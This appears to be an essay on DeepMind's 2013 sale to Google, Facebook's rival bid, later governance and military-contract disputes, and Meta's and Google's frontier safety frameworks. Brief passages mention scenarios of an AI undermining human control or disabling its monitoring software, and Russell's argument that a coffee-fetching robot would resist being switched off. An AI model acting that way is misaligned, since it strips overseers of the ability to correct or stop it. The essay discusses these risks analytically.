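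His values may well not have changed, but the rule did. Employees could once object to a proposed weapon by saying that Google had promised not to build it. Under the new rule, they have to persuade managers, who may have a contract waiting, that the weapon's harms are too large compared with its benefits.

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. The contract includes a statement that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no veto over the government's lawful decisions, and on a classified network Google would have difficulty learning what they were. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, publicly called the restrictions "meaningless weasel words" (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and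 staff burnout led to the unraveling*).

More than 580 Google employees signed a letter against the deal according to Nolan, or more than 600 according to an earlier report in Fortune (2026). Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's safety team for over two years, resigned in June, citing the contract as the trigger. In London, some staff began campaigning for union recognition in May, which Nolan describes as the first formal attempt to unionise a leading AI laboratory. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, the British conciliation service. By August, these efforts had not stopped the contract.

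OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements, so DeepMind might well have come under one even with a different owner. But Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products.

Google still turns down some military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although it told the government that it lacked the resources. Giving up that opportunity shows that its limits have some effect. But the decision covered only one project, and two months later Google signed a contract under which it could not make such decisions.

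### Hassabis gives up daily control

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stopped being chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He continued to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, an early DeepMind researcher whom Facebook had once tried to poach, took over daily control as a senior vice president, and DeepMind no longer has a chief executive. Kavukcuoglu reports directly to Pichai and, as Nolan notes, works in Mountain View, California, where Google has its headquarters.

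Officially, Hassabis wanted this. In messages that Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis told staff that AGI felt close and that he wanted the time to "focus on the big picture". Pichai wrote that the two of them had long discussed a role in which Hassabis could give his full attention to shaping AGI. Hassabis would continue to advise Kavukcuoglu from London.

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Mountain View and that the laboratory was losing its remaining independence. One said that reporting lines had been moving away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. The engineers spoke anonymously during a bad year, when Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late and well-known colleagues were leaving. They may have been inclined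 to see the worst, but the reporting line to Pichai is documented.

The Information thought the news meant little, because Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind day to day while Hassabis served as its public face. That is plausible, and Nolan's sources also describe Hassabis as a distant figure in the office. If so, Hassabis's hold on the laboratory had weakened well before August 2026, and the announcement only made this official.

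According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Kavukcuoglu wrote in his message that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed, that his main focus was Gemini, and that the laboratory had to work with "absolute intention and velocity". Nobody can tell yet whether he will be less careful than Hassabis, who was in charge when DeepMind entered the race with OpenAI.

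### Was a seat at the table worth more than a board?

Some time after the talks failed, Hassabis told Mallaby why he no longer believed in the kind of protection he had spent years seeking. "Safety isn't about governance structures," he said. He thought a board would probably make the wrong decision in a crisis, and a charter written years in advance would probably set the wrong limits. He had decided to commit to Google and earn its trust so that he could help decide safety questions when they came up. He called this growing up, and thought it was "maybe" true of Suleyman as well.

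This argument has some merit. The board that met at SpaceX achieved nothing visible, and the health panel could not stop Google from taking over its division. The worry about drawing lines too early is also reasonable. The 2013 agreement made AGI the trigger for oversight, but hard questions came up long before AGI.

But DeepMind never tried the arrangement that Hassabis gave up on. The SpaceX board did not meet often enough to be tested in a crisis, the health panel had no power to block anything, and the nine-member board of Project Mario never existed. These cases are good evidence that Google would not hand over control, but they are little help in judging what a board with real votes would have done. Hassabis also reached his conclusion after Google had refused him the alternative, when he had a strong motive to think well of what he was left with.

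The idea that DeepMind's founders could influence AI safety from inside Google has been tested for longer. The best evidence for it is Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a set of procedures for testing the company's most powerful models for dangerous abilities and limiting the risk from them. Google introduced the framework in 2024 and says it applied it to Gemini 2.0. The 2025 version covers the possibility that an AI system might deliberately undermine human control, which is very close to what worried Legg before DeepMind existed. Having DeepMind's founders inside Google probably helped bring this about. But there is no known case in which Google held back a model it wanted to sell because of the framework. Gemini 3.5 Pro was late, but the engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed neglected coding skills, not safety.

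The weapons ban is a harder case for Hassabis. It was his own red line, but he was part of Google's leadership when the company dropped it, and he co-wrote the announcement. If he privately opposed the change, his position gave him little influence. If he agreed with it, as he says, the ban was protected only until he changed his mind. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* raises the possibility that he compromised because Google was one of the few companies with the computing power he needed to build AGI. He denies this and says the world had become more dangerous. He may be right about that, but a person who depends on Google for his life's work is badly placed to judge when it should be free of its promises, which is a good reason to have outsiders on a board.

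A seat also lasts only as long as the owner wants. Under the proposed Project Mario board, Alphabet would have needed the votes of independent members to overrule DeepMind. In August 2026, Pichai could change who ran the laboratory with a message to staff. Hassabis may have been glad to go, and he may have more influence over the large questions now that he has less to do with Gemini's deadlines. But he has moved from a post with the authority to give orders to a mainly advisory one.

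Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and one of its most respected engineers, left on the same day after 27 years. He had as much influence at Google as anyone outside the top management. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that Google said the two departures were unconnected. Dean and several colleagues set up Discovery Loop as a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. He told The New York Times that the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, and that he had more freedom to do this outside a public company. DeepMind's founders had made much the same case to Google for a separate legal structure, and this time Google invested in the new company.

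## What Facebook offered and why the talks failed

Because Facebook also wanted to buy DeepMind, DeepMind could ask Google for an ethics board and about twice the price Google first had in mind. Accounts differ on how much Facebook offered, whether Google was already interested, and who broke off the talks.

### From the first offer to the dinner

According to Mallaby, who gives the most detailed account, Suleyman negotiated with Amin Zoufonoun, who ran Facebook's acquisitions, after Page had approached Hassabis. Facebook's leaders had spent part of 2013 thinking about what the company would need over the next 10 or 20 years, according to Popular Science's *Inside Facebook's artificial intelligence lab*. Facebook already used machine learning to decide what people saw in their News Feeds, but its methods were simple compared with the best neural networks of the time.

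Facebook had an obvious use for DeepMind's speciality, reinforcement learning. Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who joined Facebook that December, told Ball in an interview for the university that computers had taught themselves simple video games this way. Similar techniques, he said, could train them to choose the stories in a newsfeed, with a click on the "Like" button as the reward. In the formula behind DeepMind's Atari program, r would then stand for a click instead of points in *Breakout*.

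Zoufonoun offered a low price for DeepMind's shares, together with large signing bonuses. More than two-thirds of the money for the shares would have gone to people other than the three founders, because they owned that much of the company. The bonuses would have gone only to people who came to work for Facebook. The offer therefore shifted money from the investors to the people whose agreement Facebook needed and whom it wanted to keep.

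Suleyman also raised the question of who would govern the AI that DeepMind hoped to build, and Facebook dismissed it. Zuckerberg held most of the votes in Facebook and could have granted an ethics board himself, whereas Harrison had to win over a reluctant board at Google. An ethics board with power only over AGI would have taken little control from Zuckerberg for years, at least if he agreed with LeCun, who told Ball that machines as intelligent as people were far away. So Zuckerberg either disliked sharing control on principle or did not think the question worth much of his time.

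Hassabis then had dinner with Zuckerberg, who was enthusiastic about AI. When Hassabis asked about virtual reality and 3-D printing, Zuckerberg was enthusiastic about those too. According to *Book review*, Hassabis rejected him because he could not see that AI was more important than the other two. Hassabis went back to Page, who had told him that he had thought of Google as an AI company since it started in a garage in 1998.

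Asking about 3-D printing was a sensible way to test a potential owner's patience. DeepMind expected to spend other people's money for many years before it had much to sell. An owner who thinks AI matters more than anything else will probably keep funding it through a bad year, while one with several favourite technologies can cut whichever is doing worst.

Facebook's purchase of Oculus, a maker of virtual reality headsets, fits Hassabis's story. *How Zuck met Oculus* (Griffith, 2014) reports that Zuckerberg settled the deal over dinner at his home, about two months after Google bought DeepMind. He paid $2 billion, compared with the roughly $800 million he reportedly offered for DeepMind. Hassabis told the story to Mallaby after Facebook had renamed itself Meta and spent heavily on virtual worlds, which may have made him remember that part of the conversation better. But the Oculus deal shows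 that Zuckerberg really was interested in virtual reality at the time.

### How the offer divided the money

The structure of Facebook's offer matters as much as its size. In an example with invented numbers, Google pays $650 million, all for shares, while Facebook pays $300 million for shares and $500 million in bonuses.

| Invented example | Google | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for shares | $650 million | $300 million |
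| Paid in bonuses | None | $500 million |
| Total cost to the buyer | $650 million | $800 million |
| Founder with 10% of the shares | $65 million | $30 million plus a $100 million bonus |
| Investor with 1% of the shares | $6.5 million | $3 million |

Facebook spends $150 million more than Google, and the founder gets twice as much, but the investor gets less than half as much. Facebook pays shareholders $350 million less in total for their shares than Google does. Someone who owns a fraction *s* of the company therefore does better with Facebook only if their bonus is more than $350 million × *s*. The founder, who owns 10%, needs a bonus of more than $35 million, while an investor who gets no bonus always does worse.

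In practice the founder's advantage would have been smaller. At the top British rates of the time, tax took about 47% of a bonus but 28% of most gains on shares, which would leave the founder with roughly $75 million from Facebook and $47 million from Google. Buyers also often make such payments conditional. Olson (2025), in *Dominavimas*, the Lithuanian edition of the book *Supremacy*, mentions the bonuses that start-up founders usually receive if they stay with the buyer for four or five years. If the founder in the example had to stay that long to collect anything beyond the share price, Facebook's offer would be worth more on average, before tax, only if the chance of staying was above 35%. (Google also tied part of the founders' money to their staying, which the example leaves out.)

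### Would the shareholders have agreed?

DeepMind's investors would have made a profit either way. Hodson calculated that Thiel and other early investors earned a 5,000% return from the sale to Google, assuming a price of $600 million. At half that price, they would still have made about 25 times their money. DeepMind had raised more than $50 million, according to a source quoted in ETCentric's *Deep Learning*, so $300 million would have been about six times the total invested.

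But they would have compared Facebook's price with Google's. With the invented totals, Founders Fund's 27% stake would be worth about $178 million under Google's offer and $82 million under Facebook's. The fund would have had good reason to object, and some power to do so. British law generally lets a buyer force the last shareholders to sell only once it has 90% of the shares it bid for, although a company's own rules can set a lower threshold. The founders were also directors, with a legal duty to act for the benefit of the shareholders as a whole. They would have struggled to defend a deal that paid them large bonuses but cut the price of everyone's shares by more than half.

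Thiel also sat on Facebook's board, which gave him a conflict of interest and an easy way to complain to Zuckerberg. There is no record of what he thought of the offer.

Facebook could have satisfied the investors without spending more. If it had moved $350 million from the bonuses to the shares, the investors would have received the same amount as they did from Google. The founder with 10% would have received $65 million for his shares and, with the same proportion of the smaller bonus pool, another $30 million. The shareholders would therefore have been an obstacle to the split Facebook offered, but probably not to a sale to Facebook. If Google had withdrawn, most of them would probably have accepted even the low share price, since Thiel had already decided against investing more.

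This structure could also explain why DeepMind's investors accepted what looked like the lower offer. If Facebook was paying less for shares, Google's offer was the higher one for the investors, and they had no reason to resist the founders' choice. We can therefore learn little from their agreement about who would have prevailed in a real dispute.

### Facebook's own laboratory

Facebook announced on 9 December 2013 that LeCun would run a new AI laboratory. He had developed the convolutional network, a type of neural network especially good at recognising images. LeCun told Ball that Facebook had first called him and Yoshua Bengio, another leading researcher, for advice. When Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, asked whether he would join, LeCun said he was happy at his university and would not leave New York, and suggested other people. He repeated this to Zuckerberg by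 phone. They later met in California, and Facebook agreed to let him stay in New York and keep teaching part-time.

So many conversations must have taken some time, and Facebook was probably trying to recruit LeCun before it gave up on DeepMind. Zuckerberg did not start the laboratory because he lost DeepMind, although his remark "so we kind of did it ourselves" in Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg wanted to buy DeepMind, but its CEO used him* (2024) might suggest that he did. The laboratory may have become more important to him after he lost DeepMind.

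Zuckerberg was willing to give LeCun a lot of freedom. LeCun told Popular Science that he had more or less "carte blanche" to build the best AI research laboratory in the world, and his researchers published nearly everything they did. According to Pulse, The Information reported that both Google and Facebook wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley. Facebook would probably have dropped that demand, as Google did, given how it treated LeCun and its plan to put part of the new laboratory in London. But DeepMind's founders wanted the power to overrule Facebook on how it used their research, and Zuckerberg would not give it to them. There is no sign that LeCun, who wanted freedom to do research, asked for that power.

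Business Insider's *Facebook Just Hired A Man Who Teaches Computers To Think* reported that Zuckerberg went to Lake Tahoe for the announcement, which Facebook made at a machine learning conference there. He answered questions at the same workshop where DeepMind presented its Atari paper. He held a small reception for leading researchers the night before, and The Conversation's *Are you an expert in machine learning* says he spent the rest of his time recruiting. Explain My Data's *NIPS and the Zuckerberg Visit* (2013), written that week by two people who attended, describes armed guards at the door and rumours of one-on-one meetings and secret acquisitions. The two thought he dodged the question when researchers politely asked about the dangers of having so much data about so many people. They admitted to a strong distrust of powerful people, and one of the conference's chairs replied that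 he had found the visit exciting. Still, theirs is one of the few accounts written at the time of how Zuckerberg responded to researchers who were worried about his technology.

Facebook also tried to hire people away from DeepMind, including Kavukcuoglu, who co-wrote the Atari paper and had been LeCun's doctoral student, but he stayed. Perhaps a few dozen people in the world specialised in deep learning. DeepMind paid its researchers around $100,000 a year, and Legg told Olson that well-known people were calling them and offering to triple their pay. A former employee said that Zuckerberg was among the callers.

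Hiring people one at a time was much cheaper than buying the company. Google valued each of DeepMind's best scientists at about $10 million, which would pay a salary of $300,000 for 33 years. A bidder that lost the company could therefore still seriously damage it by hiring its staff, and the former employee thought DeepMind had to sell or others would break it up. But Kavukcuoglu's refusal suggests that money alone would not easily break up the team. Facebook could build a good laboratory without DeepMind, but could not quickly replace it. In 2015 Facebook's research laboratory had about 45 scientists and engineers, fewer than the 50 or more people DeepMind had when Google bought it.

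### Conflicting accounts

Olson tells the story in a different order. Facebook's offer came unexpectedly, while DeepMind was trying to earn money from a fashion website and had nearly finished a game about astronauts racing to the Moon. The founders worried about what Facebook might do with AGI, so Suleyman suggested a board to oversee it. Hassabis and Legg disliked the idea at first, but Suleyman persuaded them. Hassabis then told Zuckerberg that DeepMind would sell only if the board had separate legal authority over any superintelligence the company created. Zuckerberg refused, and the talks collapsed. In this version, Page's invitation to meet came later, and Google didn't suggest buying DeepMind until the end of 2013.

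If that is right, Hassabis could not have played one active bidder off against the other, because Facebook had gone before Google arrived. But most of the other evidence contradicts this, and the two sets of talks almost certainly overlapped. Mallaby dates Page's approach to June 2013, and Hodson writes that Hassabis spent much of that year negotiating the terms of the Google deal. The Information, as quoted by ETCentric, reported within days of the sale that Facebook had been in "serious acquisition talks" late in 2013. Zuckerberg also remembers competing with Google.

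Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg gives props to DeepMind's CEO for using him* (2024) reported that Zuckerberg, in his interview that year, complimented Hassabis on using Facebook's interest to get more money out of Google. People seldom invent stories in which someone outwits them, so this is good evidence that Hassabis did use it as leverage. It is weaker evidence about why the talks failed, because Zuckerberg's account covers price but not the ethics board, and by 2024 it would have been embarrassing to have refused one. Zuckerberg did not elaborate, and neither Meta nor Google's parent company answered Business Insider's request for comment.

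| Account | When Facebook negotiated | How the talks ended |
|---|---|---|
| The Information (January 2014) | Late 2013 | Reason unclear |
| Zuckerberg (2024) | At the same time as Google | Hassabis used Facebook to raise the price and chose Google |
| Olson | Before Google made contact | Zuckerberg refused to accept an ethics and safety board |
| Mallaby (2026) | After Page's first approach | Facebook brushed governance aside, and Hassabis rejected Zuckerberg after the dinner |

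According to Wikipedia's article *Google DeepMind*, Facebook reportedly ended the negotiations. This can be true even if Hassabis also rejected Facebook, because when a buyer refuses a seller's condition, each side can honestly say that it walked away. Olson and Mallaby agree on the more important point, that Facebook would not accept outside control over DeepMind's AI. Both drew on people from DeepMind, so their accounts are not fully independent, but Facebook has not publicly contradicted them.

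The amount is harder to settle. A person familiar with the offer told Olson that it was worth $800 million, not counting the founders' bonuses. If so, Facebook was offering every shareholder more than Google was. Mallaby says instead that Facebook offered a low price for the shares and put much of the money into bonuses. Two other reports fit Mallaby's version better. Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), a history of deep learning, reports that the founders would have made about twice as much from Facebook, but doesn't claim this for all shareholders. And analysts told the *Financial Times* soon after the sale that Google had offered better terms than Facebook, according to USI's *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014). That is hard to reconcile with Facebook offering $800 million for the shares, but it makes sense if Google was paying the investors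 more. Most likely, Facebook's offer came to around $800 million in total, and Olson's source, or someone before them, counted the bonuses twice.

### Was a sale to Facebook ever likely?

Facebook made a real offer and could easily afford it. It agreed to pay $19 billion for WhatsApp less than a month after Google announced that it had bought DeepMind. But Facebook lacked the founders' consent. Hassabis had probably favoured Google for some time, and he and Suleyman gained a lot from keeping Facebook interested.

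How much they gained depends on Google's final price. If it was only $400 million, Facebook's bid may have done more to secure the safety conditions than to raise the price. If it was $600 million or more, Zuckerberg's compliment to Hassabis seems deserved.

The offer was useful as a bargaining tool because DeepMind could have accepted it, and Hassabis seems to have considered it seriously. If he had only wanted a number to show Google, Suleyman's talks with Zoufonoun would have given him one, and he would have had less reason to spend a dinner finding out how Zuckerberg thought about AI. A sale to Facebook was therefore a real alternative, but only as a second choice.

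The smallest change that might have led to a sale to Facebook is Google's board rejecting the safety conditions, which Harrison had trouble getting it to accept. But Facebook had rejected those conditions too. If neither company would agree to an ethics board, Hassabis would still have preferred Google, whose chief executive put AI first, and Suleyman would have gained nothing on safety by switching to Facebook. They might have accepted a weaker promise from Google or looked again for investors.

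Facebook's chances would have been much better if Google had dropped out. Google's directors could plausibly have decided that a laboratory with no product was not worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Facebook, which was already calling DeepMind's staff, would then have been the only rich bidder left. Zuckerberg could also have won by granting the ethics board, but this would have required a larger change, because he would have had to care about something he had dismissed.

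As a rough guess, Google had a one in four chance of dropping out, and the founders would then have had an even chance of selling to Facebook, which makes the chance of a sale by that route about one in eight. Facebook would have known that it was the only buyer left, so DeepMind would probably have joined it without an ethics board, and with bonuses that gave the founders a strong reason to stay.

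## How Facebook would probably have run DeepMind

If Facebook had bought DeepMind after Google dropped out, Zuckerberg would probably have promised to leave Hassabis alone. The founders of Instagram, WhatsApp and Oculus, which Facebook agreed to buy between April 2012 and March 2014, all expected a good deal of independence.

### WhatsApp, Instagram and Oculus

| Company | Promise | What happened | How long it lasted |
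|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Facebook would let it grow independently | The founders resigned in September 2018 after Zuckerberg tightened his control | About six years |
| WhatsApp | No change in how it treated users' data | It began sharing phone numbers with Facebook in August 2016 | Two and a half years |
| WhatsApp | No advertising | Meta put adverts in one part of the app in June 2025 | Eleven years |
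| Oculus | No need for a Facebook account | Facebook required one of new users from October 2020, and dropped the rule in 2022 | Six and a half years |

WhatsApp resembles DeepMind most, because its founders also had a principle to protect. Jan Koum and Brian Acton refused to carry advertising and charged users 99 cents a year instead. According to Scientific American's *Do Words Match Deeds for WhatsApp CEO?*, Facebook planned to let WhatsApp run mostly independently, as it did Instagram. When it announced the deal, Facebook presented itself as a good home for independent-minded entrepreneurs. The privacy group EPIC (2014) asked American regulators to block the sale, pointing out that Facebook took in user data from the companies it bought. Koum answered in WhatsApp's blog post *Setting the record straight* that he cared deeply about private communication and would not have sold if it had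 meant changing WhatsApp's values.

In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share data with Facebook for advertising. The Drum's *Facebook to pay €110m for 'misleading' EU over $19bn WhatsApp takeover* (2017) reports that it halted the practice that November, after European regulators objected. The European Commission then re-examined Facebook's statements from the 2014 merger review. Pfeifle's *EU Commission fines Facebook 110M euros* reports that officials had asked whether Facebook could reliably match its users' accounts with WhatsApp's, and Facebook had said it could not. The Commission concluded that this had already been technically possible at the time. Facebook said its errors were unintentional. In the European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017), Commissioner Margrethe Vestager called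 the fine a deterrent. But the €110 million was less than 1% of what Facebook had paid for WhatsApp, and Facebook kept the company.

Acton left in September 2017 and Koum the following spring. Acton told *Forbes* in 2018 that they were receiving their Facebook shares over four years, but a clause in their contract would give them the rest at once if Facebook began making money from WhatsApp without their consent. When Acton invoked the clause, Facebook's lawyers replied that the company was only exploring ways to make money. He left about $850 million behind. DeepMind's agreement with Google had a similar weakness, because somebody had to decide when AGI had arrived. Even if Hassabis had won such a clause from Facebook, he might have ended up arguing with the company's lawyers over its definitions.

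Facebook did respect some of WhatsApp's principles. The app finished introducing end-to-end encryption in April 2016, so that even Facebook could not read people's messages, and the ban on adverts remained for seven years after the founders who set it had left.

Instagram grew from about 30 million users to a billion under its founders, Kevin Systrom and Mike Krieger, so Facebook's ownership clearly had benefits. But Systrom testified in a competition trial in 2025 that Zuckerberg had held back staff from Instagram because he saw it as a threat to Facebook's own app. Oculus's founder, Palmer Luckey, had assured customers that they would not need a Facebook account. He left in 2017 (he says he was fired), so he was no longer at the company to object when Facebook reversed that policy.

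By the end of 2018 the best-known founders of all three companies had gone, whereas Hassabis ran DeepMind under Google for twelve years. Facebook seems to have left the companies it bought alone until it wanted something from them. From DeepMind it would probably have wanted something like Horizon, software Facebook published in 2018 that used reinforcement learning to choose, among other things, which notifications to send people. Horizon is close to the newsfeed idea LeCun described in 2013, and DeepMind would have been the obvious team to build it.

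DeepMind would have had a protection that the others lacked, because its value was in a few dozen scientists who might have left with Hassabis. WhatsApp's users stayed after its founders left, so Facebook lost little by driving the founders out. The risk of losing DeepMind's scientists would have made Zuckerberg more careful with them, at least until Facebook had enough good researchers of its own.

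### LeCun's laboratory

Facebook AI Research (FAIR) was good at the things academics care about. Its researchers published their work and created PyTorch, the free software most AI researchers now use to build models. But Legg and Suleyman would have found it harder to talk to Facebook about the dangers of AI.

LeCun set out his reasons in a 2019 essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people want to dominate one another because evolution shaped them as a social species. Intelligence alone does not produce that desire, so a very intelligent machine need not have it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that a machine could be dangerous without any such desire. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is switched off. LeCun answered that anyone clever enough to build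 such a robot would also build in safeguards, and that engineers would fix bad designs as they went along.

Much of this disagreement is about whether engineers would get the chance to fix their mistakes. If dangerous behaviour shows up early, in weak systems, then LeCun is right that it is an engineering problem like any other. Legg feared that a capable system might leave no time for corrections. LeCun's argument gives a company little reason to pay for safety research years before it has a dangerous system, which is what DeepMind's founders wanted an owner to do. Zuckerberg sided with LeCun, and in 2017 he called people who talked up doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible".

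Neither Google nor Facebook has published a count of its safety researchers for these years, so any comparison is rough. By 2016, DeepMind had a team working on how to keep control of advanced AI, and FAIR had nothing comparable. Facebook's work on responsible AI dealt mainly with harm to its users, such as unfair treatment by its algorithms. In November 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to its generative AI products.

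FAIR's protein research allows a more direct comparison. Google kept funding AlphaFold. A FAIR team built a rival system and in 2022 published predicted structures for more than 600 million proteins. Meta's share price collapsed that year, and in the layoffs that followed, Meta disbanded the team of about a dozen scientists. Some of them founded a company and later joined Biohub, the research charity that Zuckerberg runs with his wife, Priscilla Chan. Zuckerberg evidently liked the science, but Meta would not fund even a small team through a bad year.

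By then AlphaFold was much further along than FAIR's project and far more famous, so Meta might have spared it. But DeepMind lost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and it would have had to justify those losses during the layoffs.

### Meta's changes of course since 2023

In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and someone leaked them within about a week. Even so, in July Meta released Llama 2 to almost anyone who wanted it.

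Meta published its first formal rules for dangerous models, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025. They covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and Meta expected to revise them as the technology changed. Two months later it released Llama 4, and the release went badly. Outside researchers found that Meta had presented its benchmark results to make the models look better than they were, according to *After AI setbacks, Meta bets billions on undefined "superintelligence"*.

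Zuckerberg rebuilt the whole organisation. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI to hire its head, Alexandr Wang, and the best of its safety and evaluation staff, and offered leading researchers pay packages of hundreds of millions of dollars. A memo that Fortune (2025) obtained put FAIR, the product teams and a new model-building group into one division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. By August, FAIR was one of four teams in the division and was responsible for long-term research, according to Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*.

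LeCun, who thought AGI would need entirely new ideas and not just larger language models, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to start a company. In June 2026, Meta made Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor known for her work on computer security, its head of AI research (Hale, 2026, *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*). She said her aim was "economically valuable" agents.

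LeCun had nearly complete freedom when he joined Facebook, and he kept much of it for more than a decade. DeepMind operated separately for about nine years before Google merged it with Brain. This suggests that Facebook was at least as patient with pure research as Google, although FAIR also cost less than DeepMind and asked for less.

#### Who decides on a release

Meta replaced its framework in April 2026. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (Meta, 2026) announced the new version and a safety report on Muse Spark, the first model from the rebuilt division. The new version covers loss of control, which Google's framework had covered the year before. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, staff first judge how much a model without safeguards could contribute to a catastrophe.

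A model counts as high-risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to one of the scenarios Meta has worked out, such as an AI disabling the software that monitors it. A model is a critical risk if merely developing it could contribute that much, or if releasing it would enable an otherwise impossible scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the danger. In either case, Meta must add safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate before release. It may continue developing a critical model only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". In 2025 it had promised, more plainly, to stop development at that point until it could make the model safer.

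Legg would recognise most of this as the sort of work he wanted. The weakness is in who applies the rules, because Wang, as chief AI officer, is responsible for both building the models and approving their release. The director of alignment and risk, who can also approve a model, works under Wang.

In August 2026 Zuckerberg added another check by giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria and review each release against them. He wrote in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that nobody, including himself, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. This partly answers the question Suleyman had asked thirteen years earlier, which Facebook brushed aside, but Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace the directors.

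Zuckerberg (2026) also wrote on X in September that Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security, without calling on other companies to do the same first. If so, that sacrifice deserves weight, and there is no equally clear case at Google. But he gave no test result or date, and Meta was rebuilding its AI division, so Muse might have been late anyway. Meta also signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal and external audits, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google among the other signatories, so the accord doesn't distinguish the two companies.

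#### Weights and the balance of power

Meta has twice reversed its policy on releasing model weights. In July 2025, as Live Science reported, Zuckerberg signalled that Meta would stop releasing its most powerful systems, and Meta later launched Muse Spark as a closed model. In August 2026 it released a small open model, covered in SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Muse Spark Open followed in October, and *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) treats that release as a change of direction. The model has 816 billion parameters, and Meta says two desktop Macs can run it. The licence limits commercial use, and Meta gave the model extra safety training because it would be open.

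In his August essay, Zuckerberg gives a theory for the return to openness that is almost the opposite of Hassabis's early plan for a single secluded project. He thinks the most dangerous situation is one in which a leading laboratory trains a powerful model and keeps it for itself. He considers the search for a single benevolent superintelligence "fundamentally flawed" because people want different things, and proposes giving everyone an AI that serves their own goals. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they ought to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now.

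The lawyer example works because each side's lawyer can answer the other's. It is less convincing for biological weapons, where an attacker may need to succeed only once and a vaccine takes time. Zuckerberg admits that history is little guide to that risk, and suggests controlling dangerous materials and approving treatments faster.

His account of self-improving AI raises a harder problem, because he supposes that such a system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same computing power. It would then outweigh everybody else once it ran on about 1% of the world's computers. Zuckerberg's remedy is for Meta and others to devote most of their computing power to people's own goals and use enough for self-improvement to keep up. But by his figures, a company could give 95% of its computers to the public and still have most of the intelligence in the other 5%, unless it shared the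 improvements quickly.

Wang sounds more worried than his employer. According to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026), he wrote in November that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained self-improvement, and criticised colleagues in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable. LeCun's dismissal of the danger is therefore no longer the view at the top of Meta's AI division, but that changed only after a model failed and new leaders took over.

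Meta made these changes while it was trying to catch up, but it would probably have made decisions about DeepMind in the same way. Zuckerberg can reorganise a laboratory, hire its new head and reverse its release policy in little more than a year, and nobody in the company can stop him.

### What Facebook had in its favour

The same power could have protected DeepMind. Zuckerberg owns roughly 13.5% of Meta, nearly all in shares that carry ten votes each instead of the usual one. This gives him 135 ÷ (135 + 86.5), or about 61%, of the vote. He had a similar majority in 2014, so he could have ignored any investor who complained about DeepMind's losses.

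Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also controlled their company through special shares, so founder control was not an advantage unique to Facebook in 2014. It became one later, when Page stepped back and DeepMind had to deal with Pichai, who had his own plans for it. Zuckerberg is still in charge, so a promise from him could have lasted as long as he stayed interested.

Zuckerberg can certainly tolerate losses. Reality Labs, the division that grew out of Oculus, lost $17.7 billion in 2024, about 27 times what DeepMind lost in 2019. But he was excited about virtual reality, and Hassabis had left their dinner doubting that AI was special to him. For much of the following decade, virtual reality would have been DeepMind's main competitor for his attention. By early 2026 AI had become the higher priority, and Meta was cutting jobs at Reality Labs.

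DeepMind's founders might also have changed Facebook, which had about 6,300 employees at the end of 2013, less than a seventh of Google's number, and no established group like Google Brain. Hassabis could have become its most senior voice on AI. Facebook would have acquired people who took the risks seriously in 2014, eleven years before it spent heavily to hire safety specialists. This is a good argument for the first few years, but Koum had a stronger position than Hassabis would have had, with a seat on Facebook's board and a product that hundreds of millions of people used, and he still could not keep WhatsApp as he wanted it.

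If Facebook had bought DeepMind in the summer of 2013, it might not have needed LeCun. But Google was most likely to withdraw around the end of the year, when Facebook had already hired him. Facebook would then have had two laboratories, LeCun's in New York and DeepMind in London, with leaders who disagreed about safety and method. LeCun thought reinforcement learning was a minor part of intelligence, while DeepMind had built its reputation on it. On the other hand, Kavukcuoglu had been LeCun's student, and the founders would not have had to report to LeCun if Zuckerberg valued them enough.

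Openness also has safety benefits. Outsiders can examine an open model's internal workings and check the company's claims, which they can do only to a limited extent through a website. Much academic research on how language models fail has used Llama for this reason. Defenders can also run the models themselves. Zuckerberg's essay gives the example of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and used open ones to repair weaknesses after a security incident.

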